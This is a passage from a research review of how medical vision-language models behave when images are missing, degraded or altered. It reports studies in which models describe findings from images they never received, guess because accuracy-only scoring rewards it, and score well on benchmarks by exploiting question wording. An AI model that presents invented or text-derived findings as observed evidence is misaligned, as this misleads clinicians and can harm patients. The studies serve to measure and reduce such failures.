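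Asadi and colleagues then repeated the test with a common type of instruction that tells the model to base its statements on the visual evidence. Developers use such instructions because they improve accuracy when there is an image. When there was no image, the instructions raised the mirage rate to between 90% and 100% for most of the models.

The invented findings also leaned towards disease. The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing image (a brain MRI, a chest X-ray, a heart tracing, a tissue slide and a photograph of a mole), 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis at all were among the most common results, but together they were outnumbered by diseases, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. A missing file could therefore lead to a healthy person being sent to hospital or, if the model invents a normal report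 as GPT-5 did, to a sick person staying at home.

### Misleading prompts and newer models

The prompts in the diagnosis experiment included the false line "number of image attachments: 1". A fair objection is that this line misleads the model, which limits what the disease figures show, since they all come from prompts that included it. The objection applies less to the 60% figure, because the prompts behind it contained no false count. A phrase like "this chest X-ray" does imply that there is an image, but so does almost any question sent after a failed upload.

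The false count is also realistic. Asadi and colleagues added it to imitate the text that some software inserts when a user attaches an image. If the software inserts that text and then loses the file, the model receives the same kind of prompt. The model should still detect that the image is missing, just as a radiologist would notice that an envelope labelled "one X-ray" was empty.

The models noticed missing images more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interfaces that other software uses. Anthropic publishes its app's instructions, and one version says that "the user might have forgotten to upload the image" and that Claude has to check for itself. Such instructions may explain part of the difference, but they are not a reliable safeguard, because adding the false attachment count raised the apps' mirage rates to about the same level as in the programming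 interfaces.

All of these models date from 2025, so their rates may no longer be current. Anthropic now tests for the problem before release. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's tests on Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set contains requests for work with tools the model does not have, and the other includes prompts that refer to missing attachments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, has a separate test for "missing-context hallucinations".

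Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely to "hallucinate inputs" than earlier models, so Claude's mirage rate has probably fallen since Opus 4.5. But the finding covers missing inputs in general, and a model could get better at noticing a missing spreadsheet without improving as much at noticing a missing X-ray.

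### Benchmark scores without images

A model that answers without an image can still be right. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Gemini models on six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. They divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with images and called the result the mirage score. Each model's mirage score averaged between 70% and 80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

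Models get some questions right without images by luck. The radiology benchmark, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes-or-no questions, so a model that was right 75% of the time with images would have a mirage score of 67% if it guessed at random without them. Luck explains less on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question. Random guessing would get 20% of the questions right, but GPT-5.1 got 44% right without images (456 of 1,042) and 61.5% with them.

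The paper also states that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the improvement from adding them, but its own counts do not fully support this. Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 MicroVQA questions (32%) correctly without images and reached 68.8% with them, an improvement of about 37 points.

A correct answer based on text alone is not always a fault. Medical benchmark questions often describe the patient, and a good doctor can sometimes name the likely disease from the history alone. The fault is in presenting that guess as something seen in an image, as with a "no fracture" report made without an X-ray. However, each question that models can answer from the text weakens a benchmark meant to measure how well they read images.

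To show how much a benchmark's text can reveal about its answers, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, with three billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Without receiving any X-rays, the model beat all the leading vision-language models on the held-out test questions and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

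The model was trained on questions from the same source, so it could learn, for example, which kinds of option tend to be correct, while the radiologists had to rely on the X-rays. Its result therefore does not make it a better radiologist. A hospital that chose software by its score on this benchmark could end up with a program that had only learned how the questions were written.

#### Telling the model to guess

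Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with silent removal, which takes out the image without changing the prompt. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess than under silent removal. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it scored higher under silent removal in 23 subjects, higher when told to guess in five, and the same in two.

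A test that tells the model to guess will therefore miss some questions that can be answered without the image. MMMU-Pro was designed to exclude questions that text-only models could solve, but GPT-5.1 answered 48% of its questions correctly without images, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model guesses cautiously when told that the image is missing, and draws on more hidden patterns when the prompt treats the image as present. That is possible, but the experiment used only one model, and the guessing prompt also asked for a reason for the chosen answer. They acknowledge that they did not identify the internal mechanism.

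#### The B-Clean filter

Their proposed repair, B-Clean, uses silent removal. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images. The researchers delete every question that at least one model got right, then test all the models on the remaining questions with images. In an optional step, they also train a text-only model on the benchmark's patterns and delete the questions it can answer.

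B-Clean, run with three models and without its optional step, removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. MicroVQA shrank from 1,042 questions to 240, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on it fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

However, the filter would delete many questions even if nothing leaked. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that all three get a question wrong is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so B-Clean would remove about half of the questions by chance alone. It removed 77% of MicroVQA, so some leakage is likely, but the deleted share overstates it.

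The remaining questions are also unusually hard for the tested models, because they include those where the text suggests a wrong answer. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning. Even those comparisons can be close. Cleaning changed the models' ranking on two of the three benchmarks, but the new order depended on about five questions on one and ten on the other.

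### Swapping the X-ray

Removing an image shows how a model behaves without one, but not whether it uses an image it does receive. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* examines this by keeping the question fixed and changing the X-ray. The study tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays.

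Five of the eight systems take images and text: Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B, Mistral-Small-4-119B, MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B. Two others, MedGemma-27B-text and DeepSeek-R1-7B, received only the question. The eighth was a conventional image classifier built on RAD-DINO.

When the researchers removed the X-ray, Gemma declined every question about whether a finding was present. Qwen and MedGemma-1.5-4B kept answering, and still correctly answered 64% and 42%, respectively, of the questions they had originally got right. The researchers then replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Gemma declined most questions when shown the cat, usually because there was "no chest", but fewer than half when shown the noise. Whenever Gemma, Qwen or MedGemma-1.5-4B answered one of these questions, the answer was "no".

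A model that falls back on "no" keeps all its correct "no" answers but loses all its correct "yes" answers, so its accuracy without an X-ray depends mostly on the share of healthy patients in the test. The size of the drop in accuracy when the X-ray is removed therefore does not prove whether the model ignores X-rays or reads them well. In a clinic, defaulting to "no" is dangerous because a corrupted file could produce a negative result. The conventional classifier, which had no way to decline, made the opposite error, answering "yes" to 84% of the questions about the cat.

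The study's main test replaces the patient's X-ray with another patient's. In a same-label swap, both patients have the same answer to the question, for example because both have pneumonia. In an opposite-label swap, they have opposite answers. A model that reads the finding from the image should keep its correct answers after a same-label swap and change all of them after an opposite-label swap.

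| System | Correct answers changed by a same-label swap | Correct answers changed by an opposite-label swap | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22% | 54% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26% | 48% | 65% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 24% | 54% | 58% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 14% | 15% | 47% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 0% | 0% | 55% |

Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5-4B clearly used the X-ray, because their answers changed much more often when swapping the image changed the correct answer than when it didn't. They still kept about half of their answers when they should have reversed all of them. Mistral's answers changed about equally often under both swaps, so they responded to the image without following the finding. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. The systems fell into the same groups on a second set of X-rays, from the CheXpert dataset.

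The accuracy scores would not have revealed this, because MedGemma-27B-text, which received no X-rays, outscored two of the systems that did. It answered "yes" to 93% of the questions about findings, and on 452 questions where every finding was present, it scored 92%, ahead of Gemma. It asked for the image on 251 of 696 questions about whether a report sentence matched the X-ray, but never declined a question about a finding. The wording of a question can therefore determine whether a model requests the missing image or answers anyway.

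Gemma's advantage over the text-only model appeared on the 1,976 questions that required the X-ray, where its balanced accuracy was 10.4 percentage points higher. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" cases, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

An opposite-label swap can show that an answer depends on the image, but not which part of the image matters. The new X-ray comes from a different person, who may also have a different tube in the chest or may have been too ill to stand. A model could base its answer on these differences instead of the disease. To test whether the models used the relevant region, the researchers blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 18% to 34% of the correct answers from Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5-4B. A black rectangle of the same size in a far corner changed 3%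 to 10%.

These models therefore use the marked region to some extent, but the low percentages do not mean their other answers were guesses. Two radiologists who read the covered X-rays changed only 38% and 13% of their own correct answers, because evidence often remained outside the rectangle. One of them also judged only half of the marked regions to be accurate.

The models' confidence did not help identify which answers relied on the marked region. Qwen's average confidence was 82% for correct answers that changed when the region was covered and 94% for those that stayed the same. Keeping only answers above a confidence threshold would therefore tend to favor those with less visible connection to the marked evidence.

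These results also allow a better comparison between radiologists and AI systems than ReXVQA does. On 200 cases split evenly between present and absent findings, two of the radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. On another 80 cases, where the finding was always present, LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering "yes" every time, while the best of three radiologists scored 81%.

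### Erasing the lesion

A more precise intervention changes only the disease. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Gurram (2026) took 219 medical images with marked lesions, including polyps, breast masses and brain tumours, and used software to replace each lesion with imitation healthy tissue. The question, such as "Is there a polyp?", stayed the same. Unlike a missing X-ray, a successfully edited image supports the answer "no", so the test measures whether a model follows the evidence, and declining is not the ideal response.

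Models might also react to the editing itself, so Gurram made a control version of each image that left the lesion intact and had an edit of the same shape elsewhere. The evidence sensitivity gap is the share of erased images on which a model denies the finding or refers the case, minus the same share for the control images. If a model does this on 60% of the erased images and 15% of the controls, its gap is 0.45. A model that always gives the same response has a gap of zero.

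Gurram tested nine commercial models at the end of October 2026:

- GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI
- Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic
- Gemini 4 Argon, 3.1 Pro Preview and 3.8 Flash from Google

The models reported between 41% and 62% of the erased lesions as present, and their gaps ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. Gemini 4 Argon did best on both measures. A small model that Gurram trained on edited images reported 9.6% of the erased lesions as present.

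Without the control edits, comparing models by how often they report erased lesions would be misleading. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older open model, reported just 5.5% of the erased lesions, but it was right on only 14% of the images that still contained a lesion. Its low rate came from rarely giving a correct positive answer.

Gurram also tried to improve the results of Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra with a cautious prompt, worked examples, more reasoning or higher image resolution. Across all conditions tested, the models still reported between 37% and 66% of the erased lesions.

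All these figures depend on the erasure having worked, and often it may not have. Two trainee doctors examined 128 of the images without knowing which had been edited, and they reported a finding on 55% of their readings of erased images. The software may have left part of a lesion behind, or the surrounding tissue may have contained other signs of disease. In either case, a model that answered "yes" could have been using real evidence. The doctors also reported findings on many of the images without lesions, so their readings are not a perfect standard.

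Colonoscopy was the only area where the readers' results suggested that the erasures had worked. The readers found a polyp about as rarely in erased images as in healthy ones, though this check used only six images of each kind. In the full set of 83 colonoscopy images, the nine models together detected 96% of the real polyps but also reported 45% of the erased ones. This is the study's strongest evidence that current models sometimes answer from the question rather than the image. The overall range of 41% to 62% is better read as an upper estimate of how often this happens.

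Making the model decline more often does not by itself fix this. Gurram proves that no decision rule can increase the evidence sensitivity gap beyond the separation already present in the signals it uses. If a model gives the same confidence to an erased polyp and a real one, any confidence threshold that withholds one answer will also withhold the other. Gurram screened 270 decision rules built around a small model, and none passed a test fixed in advance. Some made the results look better by referring more patients, but were no better at distinguishing erased lesions from intact ones.

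Sometimes a model's internal activity differs between erased and intact lesions even when its answers barely do. Researchers can look for this difference with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the internal activity. In Qwen3.5-4B, before any special training, Gurram's probe flagged erased lesions at least 55 percentage points more often than intact ones on images edited with the main tool. The model's own answers differed by only 2 points.

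Probes can also distinguish mirage answers from other answers in two open models, even when the question's wording does not reveal the difference. These results suggest two separate problems. A model may answer from patterns in the text without using its visual processing, or it may form false visual content internally and treat it as an image. Removing questions whose text gives away the answer from a benchmark can address only the first problem.

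## Tests with degraded images and incomplete cases

A blurred X-ray, unlike a missing one, may still contain some of the evidence, so someone has to decide how much blur is too much to support an answer. Tests with degraded images differ mainly in where they set that limit.

### Degraded images that still support an answer

In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) degraded medical images but kept them usable for diagnosis. They took questions about seven kinds of medical image from three existing benchmarks, then used software to add 18 kinds of fault to the images, such as motion blur and the noise of low-dose CT scans. For each fault, three radiologists looked at a continuous range of severities and marked a mild level, at which the diagnostic features were still intact, and a severe level, at which a diagnosis was difficult but still possible. The radiologists also reviewed each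 degraded image with its question and discarded about 8% of the pairs, either because the fault had destroyed the evidence or because the text gave the answer away. The finished test has 24,894 questions.

Declining one of these questions would therefore be a false abstention, at least in the radiologists' judgement. The models had to pick an answer because every question was multiple choice. The test instead measures whether a model's confidence falls with its accuracy, which matters for any system that uses a confidence score to decide when to decline.

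In Liu and colleagues' results for 40 models, the newest from 2025, accuracy on degraded images averaged 58.8%, 3.6 percentage points lower than on the clean originals. Scanning artefacts lowered accuracy most (5.4 points), followed by motion (4.6 points), and changes in intensity lowered it least (2.0 points). If mild and severe faults contributed equally to these averages, the average drop at the severe level can't have been much more than 7 points, unless mild faults somehow improved accuracy. That suggests a gentler decline than the "cliff effect" they describe, in which models tolerate mild faults and then collapse at the severe level.

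The researchers measured confidence by asking each model every question ten times and checking how much its answers agreed. Ten identical answers count as 100% confidence, and an even spread over all the options counts as zero. With four options, a seven-to-three split between two of them gives 56%. On this measure, every model's confidence exceeded its accuracy even on clean images, and the gap widened as the images got worse. Weaker models generally had larger gaps on the severely degraded images.

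Agreement is an imperfect measure of confidence, though. LLaVA-Med, which answered "yes" to everything in the X-ray swapping test, would have scored 100% agreement there without using the images. The gap between confidence and accuracy can also widen while confidence falls, as long as accuracy falls faster, so the result doesn't mean that models become more confident as images deteriorate. Still, it suggests that if a hospital repeats each question and declines to answer when the responses disagree, it would tend to miss some of the extra errors that poor images cause.

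Because all of these faults were artificial, Liu and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 questions about clinical images with real faults. The models ranked in nearly the same order. This supports using the benchmark to compare models, but it does not show that they are equally overconfident when the faults are real.

A model could also judge the image's quality directly and request a retake if the quality is poor. *MedQ-Bench* (2025) tested 14 models on assessing the quality of medical images and compared automated grading of their answers with radiologists' judgements. It found the models' skills "preliminary but unstable" and too inaccurate for reliable clinical use.

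### Pushing images past the evidence boundary

In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) degraded images until they were completely black and gave the models an explicit option to abstain. They used retinal photographs to be graded for diabetic eye disease, close-up photographs of skin lesions, and yes-or-no questions from the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. The models chose every answer from a fixed list, so nobody had to judge whether a vague reply counted as abstaining.

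They started with three models, but two were unusable. Ovis abstained on every clean retinal photograph, and LLaVA-Med almost never concentrated its probability on one option. The rest of the study covers only MedGemma, in its small version with four billion parameters. It had four steps:

1. Keep only the cases that MedGemma answered correctly and confidently from the clean image, with at least about 91% of its probability on one option. Between 33% and 59% of each dataset qualified, and the researchers sampled up to 64 cases for each correct answer.
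2. Add noise or blur to each image in 13 steps of increasing severity, and finish with an entirely black image.
3. Find the first step at which the share of confident, correct answers falls to what a model would score by always giving the commonest answer in the sample. That score was 25% for the retinal cases, 18.5% for skin and 50% for radiology. Hao and Floresca call this step the evidence boundary.
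4. Count the cases that MedGemma still answers at the boundary, whether the answers are right or wrong.

Hao and Floresca call the result of the fourth step the mirage rate. Asadi and colleagues measured a different rate, counting descriptions of images that nobody had supplied.

| Cases and type of fault | Answered at the boundary | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
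| Retina, noise | 65% | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Retina, blur | 16% | 7% | 9% | 84% |
| Skin, noise | 100% | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| Skin, blur | 100% | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| Radiology, noise | 84% | 67% | 17% | 16% |
| Radiology, blur | 87% | 67% | 20% | 13% |

The rates range from 16% to 100%, but an answer given at the boundary may still be supported, because the boundary describes the whole group and individual images can still contain the evidence. Suppose noise hides the small bleeds in most retinal photographs, but one patient has large bleeds that remain visible. MedGemma's results for the group could be no better than always giving the same answer, while its answer for that patient was still based on the visible bleeds.

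The radiology results suggest this may well have happened. MedGemma was right on 67% of those cases at the boundary, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. Many of its correct answers no longer met the confidence requirement. Hao and Floresca say that answering at the boundary does not by itself show that a prediction is unsupported.

The black images give cleaner evidence because they contain nothing to find. MedGemma correctly abstained on all 256 retinal cases, but on all 346 skin cases it answered actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch of sun-damaged skin. On the 128 radiology cases, it abstained on only 15 and answered "no" to 81.

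That habit can look like robustness. In 37 of the radiology cases, MedGemma answered correctly at every noise level and on the black image, and in 34 of those the correct answer was "no". Without the black image, these 37 cases would have counted as successes in reading noisy images.

#### Moving the option to abstain

MedGemma's perfect abstention record on black retinal photographs also depended on where the option to abstain appeared in the list. The option was originally last, and when Hao and Floresca moved it to the top or the middle, MedGemma never abstained on those images.

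Changing the order of the options also affected the lowest mirage rate in the table. At the original boundary for blurred retinal photographs, MedGemma answered 16% of cases when the option to abstain came last, 83% when it came first and 9% when it was in the middle. With the original order, calculating the fixed-answer score from all qualifying cases instead of the balanced sample moved the boundary and raised the rate to 72%. The 16% figure is therefore weak evidence that MedGemma tends to abstain on blurred retinal photographs. Its high answer rate for skin lesions was more consistent, at 69% or more at the boundary in every order tested.

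Checking MedGemma's confidence would have caught only some of its errors. At the boundary, the model usually spread its probability more widely when it was wrong than when it was right, except on noisy retinal photographs. On blurred skin images, 78.5% of its wrong answers from the boundary to the last step before blackness still met the confidence requirement from the first step.

#### Predicting abstention from internal activity

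Hao and Floresca also trained probes to predict whether MedGemma would answer or abstain at the boundary, using its internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it produced an answer. They left out the skin cases, on which MedGemma never abstained. Given one case that MedGemma answered and one on which it abstained, the probes ranked the two correctly 90% to 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

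Probes that used activity from the clean image scored 71% to 83%. The tendency to abstain was therefore partly predictable before the researchers degraded the image, in part because it varied with the correct diagnosis.

These probes predict what MedGemma will do, including when it is about to make a mistake. Gurram's probe distinguished erased lesions from intact ones, which is closer to detecting whether the evidence is there. A developer who wanted to trigger an abstention would need a signal like Gurram's, because a probe can correctly predict the diagnosis MedGemma will give for a black image without detecting that the diagnosis is baseless.

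### Covered skin lesions

Covering a lesion makes it clear that the image cannot support a diagnosis. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* reports that, in a test of 200 covered skin lesions, MedGemma-4B abstained on 12% when asked directly and on 72% when told to describe the image first.

The model also often diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, its default in that test, when it could see the lesion. On one set of uncovered photographs, it labelled nearly all cases of lupus as basal cell carcinoma, and it described a "pearly or waxy" lesion in a photograph of a different disease that showed no such lesion. Covering the lesion may therefore have made little difference, because the model already tended towards that diagnosis.

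Describing the image first increased the model's attention to it by 30% to 40% while the model wrote its response. Attention is an internal measure of how heavily the model weights each part of its input, so the increase is consistent with the model using the photograph more, but doesn't prove that it did. It may also be harder for the model to name a skin cancer right after writing that something is blocking the view.

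The prompt probably didn't raise abstention by making the model decline everything, because it also improved diagnostic accuracy on uncovered photographs. Frequent needless abstention would have lowered that accuracy. Even with the prompt, the model did not abstain on 56 of the 200 covered photographs.

The improvement may not extend to less obvious gaps. Gurram's cautious prompts did little to stop newer commercial models from reporting erased lesions. A model can describe a visible cover, but a successfully erased polyp leaves only normal-looking tissue.

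### Exam questions with details removed

Corrupting the text of a question can also remove the evidence needed to answer it. When Hao and Floresca left the radiology images clean and randomly changed half of the characters in the questions, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 100% to 44%. Its abstention rate stayed at or below about 13% for every type of change they made to the questions.

Missing information can be harder to notice than garbled text, because a case history that leaves out a blood test or a past operation can still read well. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) created such gaps in medical exam questions by having GPT-4.1-mini identify and remove the details needed for the correct answer. They then tested language models on the original and shortened questions, each with and without an option to abstain.

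The study used conformal prediction to measure uncertainty as the number of answers a model's prediction set needed to reach 90% coverage. Adding the option to abstain generally increased this number much more than removing the details that settle the diagnosis. Part of that increase may occur simply because the extra option gives the set one more possible member. Even so, the small effect of removing the details is worrying, because a model whose certainty depended on the evidence should become clearly less certain without them.

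Larger models, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step are the usual ways of improving a model's answers, but they made little difference to abstention. Turning on the "thinking" mode of Alibaba's Qwen models, in which they reason at length before answering, made them slightly less likely to abstain.

Deleting a detail from a question does not always make it unanswerable, so Machcha and colleagues asked human annotators whether abstention was appropriate in a small sample of 49 cases. The annotators judged it appropriate in 38, but the model abstained in only five of those (13%). The model also abstained in two of the 11 cases where the annotators thought an answer was reasonable.

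With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%, and even 27% is low. The other 11 cases show that a perfect model would not abstain on every shortened question. If the sample is typical, it would abstain on roughly 78% of the full set, so a rate of 100% would include many false abstentions.

### Asking before answering

When a case is incomplete, asking the patient a question or ordering a test is often better than abstaining, because it might fill the gap. In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) measured how much missing information can matter by hiding one kind at a time in 469 written cases and having Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, give a diagnosis immediately. The model's accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without the laboratory results, 16.6 without the imaging results, and about 7 when either the symptoms or the physical examination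 was hidden.

Telling a model to ask questions does not reliably recover that loss. MediQ, a 2024 benchmark, was an early test in which models could request more information about a patient. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) reports that prompting the models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse.

#### When models ask

Yang and Wu tested whether newer models request more evidence at the right time. They made 200 cases from 50 synthetic patient records by revealing the evidence in each at four levels (25%, 50%, 75% and 100%). The model could diagnose, request one more item or defer to a clinician. It received no information about how much of the record was hidden.

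The three models behaved very differently on identical evidence:

- Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the record, and still asked in 50% when it had all of it.
- Gemini 3.7 Flash quickly moved to diagnosing, and did so in 92% of cases once it had three quarters of the record.
- GPT 5.6 Terra also diagnosed more often as the evidence grew, but deferred more often than Gemini.

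At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases. Models still disagreed in 37 of the 50 cases with a complete record, so incomplete records can't be the only cause.

A record counts as "complete" in this test when the dataset has no more information about the case. A doctor with the same record might still reasonably want a blood test that it did not include, so Qwen's questions about complete records are not necessarily mistakes. The test measures how often a request can't be fulfilled more reliably than how often it is unreasonable.

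#### Whether the questions are useful

When Qwen requested more information and any items were still hidden, it received a list of them and selected one. Yang and Wu compared each selection with an item drawn at random from the same list. If a model selects well, its item should help more than the random one.

This happened in 105 cases. Qwen then gave a diagnosis in 71 of them after seeing its chosen item, compared with 60 after seeing the random item. Yang and Wu treat that difference as inconclusive, and the chosen items did not reliably lead to more correct diagnoses. The comparison may understate the value of choosing, because the random item was the same as Qwen's choice in 24 cases. Still, a question has little benefit if it leads to more diagnoses without clearly leading to more correct ones. The patient may have had another test, and the model may have become more likely to answer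 without becoming more accurate.

Yang and Wu also compared the three-way choice with a simpler one, in which Qwen could only diagnose or abstain. The three-way version avoided some wrong diagnoses but missed some correct ones.

#### Choosing better questions

Wong and colleagues' system, MedClarify, chooses its questions more deliberately. It lists possible diagnoses with a probability for each, drafts several questions and estimates how much the answer to each would narrow the list. It asks the most informative one, updates the probabilities and repeats. It treats closely related diagnoses, such as two types of pneumonia, as nearly the same, so it favours questions that separate very different diseases.

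In one test case, a 50-year-old man had severe lower chest pain caused by acute pancreatitis. A version that asked questions without MedClarify's method spent most of its ten questions on the heart, lungs and blood vessels, and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back and whether he had been drinking alcohol, and reached the right diagnosis.

MedClarify also improved accuracy more than ordinary follow-up questions did on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. With the laboratory results hidden, ordinary questions raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points over an immediate answer, while MedClarify raised it by 11.5. With the imaging results hidden, ordinary questions raised it by about 1 point and MedClarify by 23.7.

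Ordinary questions helped much more when Wong and colleagues hid all six kinds of clinical information at once in all three datasets. These questions raised accuracy by about 21 points, and MedClarify raised it by 27. Almost any sensible question is informative when a model has only a patient's age, sex and main complaint, but finding the one important gap in an otherwise full history takes more skill.

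These tests all simplify the conversation. MedClarify questioned a simulated patient, and Qwen only had to choose from a list. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a second language model supplies the information, but it answers only questions that match a prepared list and replies "Not sure" to everything else. Such a test can underrate a model that asks a useful question the designers did not anticipate.

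MedClarify's method also ignores how much harm an answer would prevent, because it values a question by how far the answer would narrow the diagnosis. A question that rules out a heart attack may matter far more than one that separates two mild stomach complaints, even if both reduce the uncertainty equally. The method also leaves out the time and money that laboratory tests and scans require, whereas simulated answers arrive at once.

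Asking questions does not remove the need to decline, because the system's best answer may still be more likely wrong than right. In the cases with all six kinds of information hidden, MedClarify asked roughly nine questions per patient, and its first-choice diagnosis was then correct in 36% to 48% of cases, depending on the dataset.

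## Experiments in training models to decline

Most tests of language models count only correct answers, so "I don't know" earns the same zero as a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one of the main reasons models guess. Developers train and select models to do well on such tests, so the models learn to answer even when unsure, like students guessing on a multiple-choice exam. If this is right, scoring answers differently should change how models behave, and several groups have tried doing so.

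### How scoring rewards guessing

If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing is never worse than declining. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and declining earns none. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini gets more than three quarters of them wrong, yet it has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

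Taking points off for errors makes abstaining the better choice when a model is unsure enough. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 4. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 80%. For a penalty of L, the threshold is L/(1 + L). This is Chow's rule in another form, and Kalai and colleagues cite Chow for the idea of penalising errors. They propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can decide whether to guess or abstain based on the harm a wrong answer would do.

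One experiment on SimpleQA tested a simple safeguard with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy (Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. But when the same responses were scored with one point deducted for each error, the safeguard raised all four models' average scores, Gemini's from 0.43 to 0.52. When questions came with a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

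*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) suggests that stating the penalty has little effect on its own. The study tested 11 leading models on questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with stated penalties of 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions while getting more than 10% wrong, and higher penalties barely changed this. The models in the SimpleQA experiment, however, abstained more as the stakes rose. The difference may come from the questions, since models may be better at detecting that they never learned an obscure fact than at detecting a slip in their own reasoning.

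Mohamadi and colleagues built a penalty for wrong answers into the training. They used reinforcement learning, which has a model produce many answers and adjusts it towards those that earn a high reward. On logic puzzles, a small model trained without a penalty answered nearly everything and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, its errors fell below 2%, and it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, it learned to decline every puzzle.

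On harder mathematics problems, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% of all problems to 2.75%, but correct answers also fell, from 88.6% to about 63%. The model lost roughly three correct answers for each error it avoided, which is worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a correct answer is good. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers to 6.25%, while correct answers fell only to 87.6%.

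The same trade-off appeared on MedMCQA, a set of written medical exam questions, and on a second exam set that the researchers had not used in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also applies a three-way reward to MedMCQA. In some of its runs, the model first trains on questions whose answers the researchers replaced with "I don't know", either at random or wherever the original model was wrong.

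All of these rewards teach a model to decline when it is likely to be wrong, which doesn't solve the missing-image problem. In the earlier example, a "no fracture" answer given without an image is right 97% of the time, which is above the 80% threshold. Declining would score higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer were above 32, and a model trained with that penalty would probably also decline sharp X-rays on which it was 95% sure.

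### When accuracy training weakens the use of images

Rewarding only correct answers may also make a model rely less on the image. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared three versions of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 medical image questions. One was the original, one was trained by reinforcement learning on text-only medical questions, and one was trained the same way on questions with images. The version trained with images was the most accurate, at 58.8% against 56.5% for the original. But when the researchers swapped the image, it changed only 39.8% of its answers, while the original changed 48.2%.

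They conclude that about 60% of the trained model's answers ignored the image entirely. That is too strong, because some swaps leave the correct answer unchanged, as in the earlier X-ray test. The drop between the two versions is better evidence, though it comes from one family of models and a small test. The rise in accuracy is also uncertain. A follow-up, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026), found no significant accuracy gain from either kind of reinforcement learning. (It reports almost the same figures for the three models but describes the altered image as a scrambled version of the original, not as a different image.)

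The follow-up also reports accuracy without images, and this result is more worrying. The original model scored 34.5% without images, and the version trained with images scored 54.8%, only four points below its score with them. Some of that increase could come from the trained version declining less often, because a response that requests the missing image gets no credit.

Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* includes an example in which the question was whether the liver was normal, but the image was a chest X-ray instead of an abdominal CT scan. The version of the model trained on text alone noted in its reasoning that the image did not match the question, but still reported a normal liver. The version trained with images declined to answer, even though it was the least sensitive to image changes overall.

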